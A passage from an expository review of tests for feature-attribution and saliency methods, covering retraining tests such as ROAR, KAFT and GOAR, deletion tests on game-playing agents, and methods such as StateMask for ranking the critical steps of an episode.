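Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores also doesn't solve the duplicate-feature problem. In the opening example, $x_2$ still has a score of 0, and it stays in the data, where the new model can use it.

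### Is it better to keep the top features?

Cai and colleagues prefer KAR, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels. They argue that an explanation scores well under ROAR only if it finds every feature relevant to the task, which is too much to require of a description of one model. KAR requires only that the features an explanation identifies are useful.

Cai and colleagues complain that KAR seemed to separate methods poorly only because the comparison with ROAR mixed signed and squared scores, and the original figures support them. KAR separates signed methods about as well as ROAR does, and ROAR has a large advantage only with squared ones. On Birdsnap with a tenth of the pixels left, three signed methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients) span 7.9 points in KAR and 8.5 in ROAR. In Cai and colleagues' own experiments with three signed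 methods, the spread was wider in KAR on CIFAR-10 (11.3 points against 10.1) and STL10 (11.6 against 5.2), and wider in ROAR on MNIST (8.1 against 4.6).

Full retraining still measures a new model, so Cai and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the original one. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) starts from the original weights and trains briefly on pictures that show only the top pixels. KAFT-C updates only the last layer, or classification head, and runs 100 times faster than full retraining. |RAFT-C| also updates only the head, but it removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores.

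Freezing every layer except the head helps when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are duplicates. If the frozen layers use only $x_1$, retraining the head cannot make the network use $x_2$, so an explanation that marks $x_2$ as important will correctly fail the keeping test.

These are the accuracies after altering 90% of the pixels. For KAFT-C higher is better, and for |RAFT-C| lower is better.

| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
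|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KAFT-C | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| MNIST | \|RAFT-C\| | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | \|RAFT-C\| | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 | 19.65 |
| STL10 | KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |
| STL10 | \|RAFT-C\| | 15.30 | 13.20 | 14.50 | 13.16 |

Integrated gradients scores best in every KAFT-C comparison. The removal results are weaker, since on CIFAR-10 removing pixels by any of the three methods hurt the model slightly less than removing them at random, at least at this level. Head-only tuning also corrects distribution shift only partly. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives 15% accuracy on STL10 with KAFT-C but 60% with full retraining, which suggests that the frozen layers still handle mostly blank pictures badly.

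Cai and colleagues take the results as support for their tests because the methods ranked as expected from theory, with integrated gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient last. This reasoning is partly circular, since the tests are meant to find out which methods are good. Integrated gradients also has an advantage because the test fills the removed pixels with that method's own reference input.

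On ImageNet, integrated gradients was expected to win but failed in one case: with the transformer SwinT, KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| could hardly distinguish it from random rankings. This time Cai and colleagues accept the tests' result and look for the fault in the method. One possible cause is that the effects of different inputs cancel out. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0 at the point (1, 1) relative to (0, 0), because the gradient is zero all along the straight line between them, even though changing either input alone would change the output. Adding noise along the line breaks the cancellation, and the smoothed version of integrated gradients recovered on SwinT.

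### Blurring a map improves its score

Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR score, although the blur doesn't use the model. Song and colleagues develop this point in a 2026 version of their paper, using the data processing inequality. By this theorem, a procedure applied only to the map cannot produce output that contains more information about the model than the map did.

They first show that a ROAR score can improve even when the importance maps lose all information about the model. Suppose an example consists of two random bits and its label is the first bit. A map ranks the two bits in an order that depends on the model, so removing the top-ranked bit makes the label unpredictable in some cases and leaves it predictable in others. If we replace every map with one that always ranks the first bit on top, the maps no longer contain any information about the model. But removing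 the top-ranked bit now always makes the label unpredictable, which gives the best possible ROAR score.

The example only shows that such improvements are possible, since a different fixed map would have made the score worse. To test whether ordinary blurring produces them, Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (200 bird species). They processed the maps with either a Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each score with the largest in its 3×3 neighbourhood. For each filter, they compared processed and unprocessed maps in 81 cases, covering nine kinds of map, three datasets and removal levels of 10%, 30% and 50%.

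The Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and the maximum filter improved it in 74. With ROAD the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the deleted regions does not remove the effect. Only Grad-CAM gave inconclusive results, probably because its maps are already coarse. These counts show only the direction of the change, and Song and colleagues say that individual differences can be small.

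A comparison of two random controls on CUB-200 gives a better sense of how much shape can matter. One control removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
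| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither control uses the model, yet at 90% removal they differ by 57 points. This shows that matching the shape of the removed regions matters in retraining tests as well as in deletion tests. The best ranking that Hooker and colleagues found on Birdsnap, another set of bird photographs, left 5.2% accuracy after 90% removal. The match with 5.3% may be a coincidence, because the datasets and training differ.

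Blurriness also predicts which methods do well. Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each map, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores and is low for blurry maps. In a straight-line fit across methods, total variation accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. This doesn't show that blur caused most of the differences, because objects are compact, so a method that correctly finds the object the model relied on will also tend to produce a smooth map.

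*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) had reported the effect earlier on a smaller scale. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, the paper's detailed maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and smoothing them closed the gap. Both methods did much better than integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which caused no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed.

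Signs and blur together could explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored best on the original benchmark. Both methods ignore signs, and averaging over noisy copies may make their maps more coherent. This would fit the earlier finding that neither squaring nor averaging helps much alone. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Song and colleagues measured how much each factor contributed, and other factors may matter too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, for example, Grad-CAM maps with more noise scored better on ROAR, which is hard to explain by a bias toward blur.

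The data processing argument also has a limit, because a procedure that adds no information can still make a map more faithful. If a method ranked features in exactly the wrong order, reversing the ranking would correct it without any new information about the model. Blurring may similarly average out noise in the scores. Song and colleagues therefore show that a better ROAR score is not evidence of more information about the model, but they do not show that the blurred maps are less faithful. They recommend that researchers keep using ROAR with caution and report total variation alongside it.

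### Removing directions instead of pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One attribution scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), which matches the difference, and another scores them (2, 1, 0). A retrained model can separate the classes using either of the first two pixels, so accuracy falls only when both are gone. This takes two removals under either attribution, so ROAR does not show which is better.

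Their test treats the attribution as a direction and gradually moves the image the opposite way:

1. Subtract a multiple of the attribution from each image.
2. Add a little noise and run a diffusion model to turn the result back into a realistic image.
3. Train a new model on the altered images.
4. Repeat with larger multiples, and count every example that the model has misclassified at any step so far.

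The second step guards against leakage, because an attribution subtracted from an image leaves a pattern that a new model can learn. When Park and colleagues skipped this step, every method did worse than random.

Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, where the correct direction was known, and mixed that direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave better scores to the more accurate directions, while ROAR and ROAD scored all of them nearly the same. They also used tabular data with simple models, such as logistic regression, whose coefficients show what the model uses. In these tests, methods that described the model more accurately tended to get better GOAR scores but worse ROAR scores. On Adult, an income dataset, agreement with the true top features had a correlation of +0.97 with the GOAR score and −0.75 with the ROAR score. On HELOC, a credit dataset,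 the correlations were +0.95 and −0.63.

GOAR has its own bias towards the gradient, since moving against the gradient is the quickest way to lower a model's score with a small change. Other importance scores may measure how much a pixel matters, which is not the same as how much to subtract from it. Park and colleagues accept that removing whole pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

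The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best across Park and colleagues' image and tabular datasets. KAFT-C ranked integrated gradients above both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Park and colleagues also used, though with different networks. Both tests are meant to fix problems with ROAR, and each gives higher ranks to attribution methods whose definition resembles its own way of removing features.

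## Do saliency maps show what drives an agent's actions?

A policy takes in an observation and scores each action, much as a classifier scores each class. A deletion test therefore applies directly, with the tester tracking the score of the originally chosen action. Depending on the training algorithm, that score is either the action's probability or an estimate of the reward that will follow it.

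### Deleting parts of the screen

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested maps this way on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a motorway-driving simulator. They delete or insert one pixel at a time, up to a preset fraction, and after each change they record the probability of the action $a$ that the agent originally chose in state $s$:

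$$\pi(a \mid s \odot m' + r \odot (1 - m'))$$

The mask $m'$ is 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden, and $r$ is a replacement picture. The deletion test starts with a mask of ones and the insertion test with a mask of zeros.

The replacement picture is the game's background, so deleting a shark in the submarine game Seaquest leaves empty sea. Mario and the racing game Enduro use the background colour of each state. The others use a flat colour: blue for Ms. Pac-Man, black for VizDoom and grey for the driving simulator.

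Zuo and colleagues' own method, VisionMask, is a second network that draws one map per action. They train it so that the agent still picks the action when it sees only the marked pixels, and has no preference when it sees only the unmarked ones. These are the areas under the curves, in per cent, for VisionMask and for the best of five other methods in each column:

| Task | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best other | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other |
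|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 20.4 | 18.9 | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro | 32.9 | 33.3 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 6.4 | 7.6 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 17.0 | 18.8 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 14.2 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 19.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

VisionMask wins 11 of the 12 comparisons, but its lead in deletion is at most 1.8 points. The insertion test also favors VisionMask, because the method's training objective is close to what that test measures and uses the same replacement picture. The comparison has no random control.

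The driving scores are especially hard to interpret. The driving agent has five actions, so an agent with no preference would give each one a probability of 20%, and all six methods have deletion scores between 19.8 and 20.9. This is probably because the agent estimates rewards, which Zuo and colleagues convert into probabilities. If the estimates for two actions are close, their probabilities are nearly equal, even though the agent always picks the action with the higher estimate. The test can then barely distinguish a good map from a bad one.

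The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In a separate comparison on Mario, changing the replacement from background to black improved VisionMask's deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8 but worsened its insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7. Training and testing both use the replacement picture, so we can't tell whether the maps changed or only their scores.

### The choice of action and the value of the position

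Many game-playing agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs). For each action $a$ in a state $s$, a DQN estimates the Q-value, which is the future reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The Q-value has two parts:

$$Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)$$

$V(s)$ measures how good the state is, and the advantage $A(s, a)$ measures how far the action's Q-value is above or below $V(s)$. Suppose an agent gives "left" a Q-value of 10 and "right" a Q-value of 12, and covering the score display lowers both by 5. The Q-value of the chosen action, "right", falls from 12 to 7, but the agent still prefers it by the same margin. The display would therefore count as important in a test that records Q-values but not in one that records advantages.

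Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured the two separately. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and tested five methods that work by altering the input:

- Occlusion covers one square at a time and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- Noise Sensitivity blurs one small circle at a time and adds up the changes over all actions.
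- SARFA looks for changes that are specific to the chosen action.
- RISE uses random masks.
- LIME divides the screen into patches, blacks out different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs.

They ran only an insertion test, because they thought a deletion test was too similar to the way these methods make their maps. Starting from a fully altered screen, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, on 1,000 states per game. The hidden pixels were either black or random noise. These are the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better and the Q-value rows are not on the same scale as the advantage rows:

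| Output and fill | Occlusion | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

With black fill, SARFA had the best advantage score in three of the four games. Occlusion had the best Q-value score in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and versions of LIME had the best in the other two. In the examples Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA's maps never marked the in-game score, whereas all the other methods regularly did. This fits the difference between advantages and Q-values, because the in-game score is a good indication of how well the game is going but may be of little use for choosing which way to move.

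With noise fill, the advantage results were poor everywhere. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map scored slightly higher than every method. Huber and colleagues then changed how two of the methods alter the input. Switching occlusion to grey squares raised its Q-value score on Ms. Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98, and switching SARFA to noise raised its advantage score from −0.74 to 1.12. But both fell to roughly the random level when the test used black fill, despite a search over 4,918 parameter settings for ones that did well on all four variants of the test. Each map therefore mainly shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change to the input.

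The team also repeated the 2018 sanity checks on these agents. Most of the maps changed as they should when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when only the output layer was randomised, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. Measuring the change in the chosen action alone, as occlusion does, largely fixed the problem.

### Moving an object instead of blurring it

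People usually describe an agent's saliency maps in terms of objects and plans, such as "the agent is aiming at the gap in the wall". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about Atari agents. Forty tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three, the experimenters suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside the agent. It ignored the pellet and repeated its usual moves.

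Blurring an object tests a different claim from moving it. Blurring the ball in Pong tests whether the agent's output depends on those pixels in that frame, using a screen the game could never show. Moving the ball up and letting the game redraw the screen tests whether the agent responds to the ball's position. An agent that had memorised a sequence of screens might react strongly to the blur yet fail to follow the ball when it moves. The pixels would affect that agent's output, but it would be wrong to conclude from the blur that the agent tracks the ball.

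Atrey and colleagues ran three such experiments with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the positions of objects and other game variables. They trained their agents with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together.

The first experiment used Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, so people conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways to move the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

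The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the score, reset it to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward over time, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score hardly changed. With maps based on masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in salience and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

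In the third, the researchers tested the impression that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their salience in object-based maps, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. Blur-based maps showed a weak pattern in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. But the pattern did not reliably appear when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something in the game other than distance produced it.

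Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments support this but don't show that the maps were unfaithful. The Breakout and enemy experiments measured how the map changed, not how the agent acted. If the agent had learned to use a tunnel only on the right-hand side, a faithful map would also fade when the tunnel moved left. In the score experiment, the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the display, since tampering with it changed the reward. The map could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would lower the reward.

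Editing the game does not fully remove distribution shift either. An Amidar score that counts down from 3,000 appears in a clear image, but the agent never saw the score count down in training.

Erasing a whole object is a compromise between blurring and moving it. In one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, Mario faces a brick wall and the agent jumps right. Erasing the wall makes the agent jump right with acceleration, while erasing the ground behind Mario doesn't change the original action. The second edit is a useful control because it shows that not every missing object changes the action. But this is a single example that the researchers chose.

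### A distractor that the map barely marks

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with performance over whole episodes. They trained agents to move two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to a red ball. Some agents saw only a camera image, and others also received readings from the arm's joints. Some trained with domain randomisation, in which the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the target.

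The researchers then placed a red cube in the scene as a distractor. They drew maps by covering small circles with the matching part of an average image. They had tried blurring first, but some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target. These are the shares of targets that the agents reached:

| Agent | Cube marked on the map? | Without cube | With cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, no randomisation, camera only | Strongly | 99.5% | 27.4% |
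| Jaco, no randomisation, camera and joints | Barely | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Fetch, randomisation, camera only | No | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomisation, camera and joints | Yes | 99.7% | 96.3% |

The two Jaco agents lost over 70 points each, although one map marked the cube strongly and the other barely marked it. The Fetch agent whose map marked the cube lost less than the one whose map did not.

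The maps come from the best of the five agents trained under each condition, while the success rates in the table average all five. Dai and colleagues also tested the best agents separately, with the cube in nine places. The best Jaco agents reached 18% and 20% of the targets, so the mismatch between map and performance also holds for them. The best Fetch agents reached 50% and 49%, so the cube harmed both about equally, whether or not the map marked it.

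This is evidence against inferring an agent's robustness from a map, but the maps may still be accurate for the frames they explain. Each map explains a single moment, and the cube may matter more at other moments, such as when the arm has to choose between the cube and the ball. These agents also have a memory, so a cube seen a few frames ago can affect the current action even if covering it now changes nothing. The maps also add up changes over all the actions, as Noise Sensitivity does, so they may reflect changes that have little to do with the arm's next move.

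Viewers can easily miss a weak highlight, as a different test on the same agents shows. One Jaco agent was trained with randomisation and without joint readings, so it had to find its own arm in the image. Its map appeared to show nothing around the arm, but Dai and colleagues say that the highlight was there and hard to see. When they made the arm invisible, the agent's success rate fell from 65% to 0.7%, although part of that fall may have occurred because the altered image was unfamiliar.

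### One action compared with a whole episode

A deletion test on one frame and a test over a whole episode measure different effects. For a feature $F$, such as the ball or the score display, these are

$$\Delta_{\text{action}} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s \text{ without } F)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid F \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid F \text{ masked throughout}]$$

where $G$ is the return.

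Masking part of the input can greatly change an agent's actions without affecting its score. In Pong, masking some detail while the ball flies towards the opponent might change the agent's action from "up" to "stay" without making it lose a point.

Testing one frame at a time can also understate a feature's importance. Suppose an agent walks 100 steps along a cliff edge, and masking a feature lowers the probability of the safe action from 0.99 to 0.97 at every step. A one-frame test shows a drop of only 0.02, but the chance of completing the walk falls from about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) to about 5% ($0.97^{100}$). Mistakes can also take the agent into situations it would not otherwise have reached, and a test on recorded frames does not include those situations.

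Feature attributions can also explain the return that an agent expects, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes. In its dice game example, a die gets a negative attribution exactly when the best policy would roll it again. But an estimate can depend on a feature that has no effect on the actual return. For example, a high score on the display might make an agent expect more points just because good games tend to have high scores.

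### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine saliency maps with tests of behaviour. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and track these averages during training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change must come from the agent's weights. They say the averages cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they also alter the environment, for example by changing the colours of the bricks and the score display in Breakout.

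They studied four training algorithms on Atari games, a custom version of Pong, and simulated human bodies that perform visual tasks. Differences in the profiles accompanied measurable differences in behaviour, and other saliency methods gave the same main results. These findings are more encouraging than Atrey and colleagues', but the two are compatible, because saliency totals for an object may help predict how agents differ even if a single map is a poor guide to an agent's strategy.

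*ReShap* (2026) uses Shapley values to build simpler policies for agents in two Atari games and one physics simulation. It evaluates these policies by comparing their performance with that of the original agents and by running a study with human participants. One Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action throughout, and its attributions were close to zero, as they should be when an agent's actions don't depend on its observations.

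Of the older findings, the effect of the replacement value has the most support. It appears in Huber and colleagues' benchmark, in Zuo and colleagues' Mario results and in the blurred spots that misled Dai and colleagues' robots. Beylier and colleagues and *ReShap* do not repeat the score experiment in Amidar or the cube test, so those results still need independent confirmation. The range of environments is also narrow, since most experiments on saliency maps for agents have used Atari games, where objects are few and easy to separate from the background, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

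## How do we test which moments of an episode matter?

We can test a claim about critical states much as we test a claim about pixels. The experimenter lets the agent act normally except at the highlighted steps, replaces its actions there, and measures how much the return $G$ changes. For a single step $t$, the effect is

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{the agent chooses every action}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{the action at step } t \text{ is replaced}]$$

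*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) ranks an agent's decisions by this effect, using random actions as replacements. Measuring the effect for every step is slow. If an episode has 200 steps and each needs 100 replays to average out chance, explaining one episode takes 20,000 replays. Most methods therefore use a faster way to estimate which steps matter, and experimenters then check the highest-ranked steps with action replacement.

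### What should replace the agent's action?

The experimenter can replace the agent's action with a random action, a fixed default such as "do nothing", or the agent's previous action. This choice affects which moments look important, just as the replacement value affects which pixels look important in an image test. If a robot is walking down a corridor, repeating its previous action keeps it walking, so only the turns look important. A random action might turn the robot around, so the straight stretches look important too.

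Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, expected a default action suited to the task to work better than random actions, and mostly used "repeat the previous action". When they reran their experiments with random actions, the results were similar or slightly worse, with a difference of 10% or less in most games. But they also made new rankings using random actions, so this doesn't show that a ranking made with one replacement action works with another.

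A random draw can also pick the action the agent would have taken anyway. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, this happens half the time. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) excludes the agent's own action from the draw, so with only two actions, the "random" replacement is always the opposite of the agent's choice.

### Estimating importance from Q-values

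If an agent estimates Q-values, a simple measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Scoring a state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values needs no replays, but the score can disagree with the measured effect of changing the action, even when the Q-values are exact. Suppose an agent has six actions. In state A, five of them have a Q-value of 10 and one has a Q-value of 0. In state B, the best action has a Q-value of 10 and the other five have 4. The gap is 10 in A and 6 in B, so A looks more important. But replacing the agent's choice with a random other action lowers the expected return by only 2 on average in A, where most alternatives are just as good, and by 6 in B.

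LazyMDP, one of the methods Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, subtracts the average Q-value instead of the minimum. This gives 1.7 for A and 5 for B, which ranks them correctly. If the Q-values are exact and the agent always picks the best action, this measure equals the expected loss from taking one action uniformly at random.

An agent's value estimates may be poor for actions it rarely takes. Cheng and colleagues add that value functions tend to give similar values to neighbouring states, which makes it hard to single out a step. Yu, Guo and colleagues object in *AIRS* that a value function averages over possible futures, whereas the user may want to know why one episode succeeded or failed.

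Another method in the comparison, Value-max, ranks states by their value, $V(s)$, but the next action may hardly matter in a very good state. In one game of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building armies, the agent had already destroyed the enemy's army, and its units would have won automatically. Those last states should have a very high value, even though the agent's actions in them hardly mattered.

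Some researchers use "important state" differently. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) look for intermediate goals, such as the doorway to the next room, which are not necessarily the states where a wrong action does the most harm.

### Ranking decisions with a method for finding bugs

Pouget and colleagues borrowed a technique from software testing called spectrum-based fault localisation. Programmers use it to find the lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. The version for agents has four steps:

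1. Run many episodes. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, decide at random whether to use the default action there, and keep to that decision for the rest of the episode.
2. Mark each episode as a pass or a fail, for example by whether its return exceeds a threshold.
3. For each state, count how often the agent followed its own policy there in passing and in failing episodes.
4. Rank the states by how strongly following the policy goes with passing.

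The researchers used four scoring formulas. One of them, Tarantula, looks for causes of failure in a program. Applied to success instead, it becomes

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{P}{P + F}$$

where $P$ is the share of passing episodes in which the agent followed its policy at $s$, and $F$ is the same share for failing episodes, counting only episodes that visited $s$. If the agent followed its policy at $s$ in 90% of passing episodes and 40% of failing ones, the score is 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. A state where the decision makes no difference scores about 0.5.

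To test a ranking, they built pruned policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. A good ranking should recover most of the original reward with few states restored. These are the percentages needed to recover 90% of it, for the fault-localisation ranking and a random one:

| Environment | States restored, ranking | States restored, random | Steps using the original policy, ranking | Steps using the original policy, random |
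|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| MiniGrid (a grid maze) | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| Space Invaders | 30 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Phoenix | 30 | 92 | 97 | 92 |

The ranking looks much better when we count states than when we count steps, because an agent visits some states far more often than others. In Phoenix, restoring the original policy in 30% of the states means following it on 97% of the steps, which is more than the random ranking needs. In 9 of the 17 Atari games where the pruned policy recovered 90% of the reward, it used the original policy on over 90% of steps. The comparison also favours the ranking a little, because the researchers used the best of their four formulas at each point.

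In the other six Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90% of the reward, even with every ranked state restored. Atari games have so many states that the agent kept reaching ones that had not come up during the ranking, where it took the default action. This happened even though Pouget and colleagues had merged similar screens by shrinking them to 18×14 grey pixels.

McNamee and Chockler replaced the fault-localisation scores with the direct effect of each decision and tested both measures in twenty grid mazes with lava. Policies pruned using either measure performed about equally well. McNamee and Chockler prefer the direct effect because it is easier to interpret.

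### Scoring a run of steps

When an agent's action changes, everything after it may change too, so an experimenter cannot simply edit the action in a recording. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, a paper from 2021, solve this by replaying the game. EDGE itself learns to predict the final reward from recorded episodes and takes a step's importance from its weight in the prediction. Their test works with any method that ranks steps:

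1. Take the top $K$ steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions for the length of the run.
4. Let the agent finish the game, and record the change in reward.

Cheng and colleagues use the same test. If $l$ is the length of the run, $L$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, their fidelity score is

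$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

A higher score is better, except in Guo and colleagues' paper, which defines the score with the opposite sign. If the reward does not change, the first logarithm is minus infinity, so a tester has to average the changes before taking the logarithm or add a small constant.

The score ignores every highlighted step outside the longest run. Suppose a method highlights 20 of an episode's 200 steps, and the longest run has 10. If randomising those 10 changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.5/0.05), or 2.3. A second method also highlights 20 steps, but its longest run has only 2. It gets the same score if randomising those 2 changes the reward by a tenth of the maximum, even though the test leaves out its other 18 steps. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs as a future improvement.

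The fidelity score also has no random control. Yu and colleagues build one into their measure, the relative reward difference:

$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\text{select}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

$R_{\text{origin}}$ is the original reward, $R_{\text{select}}$ is the reward after randomising the highlighted steps, and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the reward after randomising steps chosen at random. An RRD of 1 means the explanation is no better than chance. They tested agents for driving, disguising malware, cryptocurrency mining and moving through a hacked computer network. They randomised a window covering 5% of the steps in long episodes and a single step in short ones. Their own method, AIRS, also predicts the reward from recorded episodes but computes separate weights for each episode. It had the highest RRD in every application, though its lead was small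 on one of the two network layouts.

### StateMask

StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to find steps where the agent can act at random without changing its return. At each step, the mask takes the state as input and outputs 0 to keep the agent's action or 1 to replace it with a random one. The less likely the mask is to replace the action, the more important the step.

The original agent $\bar\pi$ stays fixed. If $\pi$ is the agent with the mask applied and $\eta$ is the expected return, training minimises

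$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$$

A mask that never replaced an action would bring this gap to zero, so Cheng and colleagues require the mask to randomise at least a fraction $c$ of the actions on average. They also designed the training so that the gap should never grow. For example, if the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 8, the next version of the masked agent must earn between 8 and 12.

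The absolute value matters when the agent plays badly. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mask that maximised the return. It learned to randomise the weak agent's mistakes, so the masked agent played better than the original, and the steps that lost the game looked unimportant.

In practice, training replaces the strict requirement with a bonus for randomising. Cheng and colleagues set the weight of this bonus to zero in five of the ten games, so in those games nothing in the objective rules out a mask that keeps every action. Their scores may depend partly on how training started and when it stopped, although varying the weight made little difference to fidelity in the two games where the researchers checked.

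The ten tasks were:

- CartPole, Pong and Pendulum, in which the agent swings a rod upright
- You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend, two contests between simulated humanoid robots
- StarCraft II
- the board games Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough
- DouDizhu, a card game for three players

Applying the mask changed the return by 5.17% on average, from nothing in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every game, whether the test used the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps. Cheng and colleagues also forced the agent to act randomly at the top-ranked steps in fresh games. These are the changes in winning rate, in percentage points, with 10% of steps randomised:

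| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.04 | −0.40 | −36.17 | −84.90 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.64 | −14.80 | −28.87 | −35.93 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −10.46 | −24.57 | −28.33 | −28.37 |
| Connect 4 | −33.33 | −26.30 | −22.57 | −35.37 |
| Breakthrough | −6.53 | −18.00 | −18.90 | −88.73 |

StateMask's lead is very large in Breakthrough but negligible in Kick-And-Defend. In some games it shrinks as more steps are randomised. At 30%, Value-max matches StateMask in You-Shall-Not-Pass, and all four methods tie in StarCraft II. Value-max's result in Pong fits the objection to ranking by $V(s)$, since the method may be picking moments when the agent is about to score whatever it does.

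### Critical states from video

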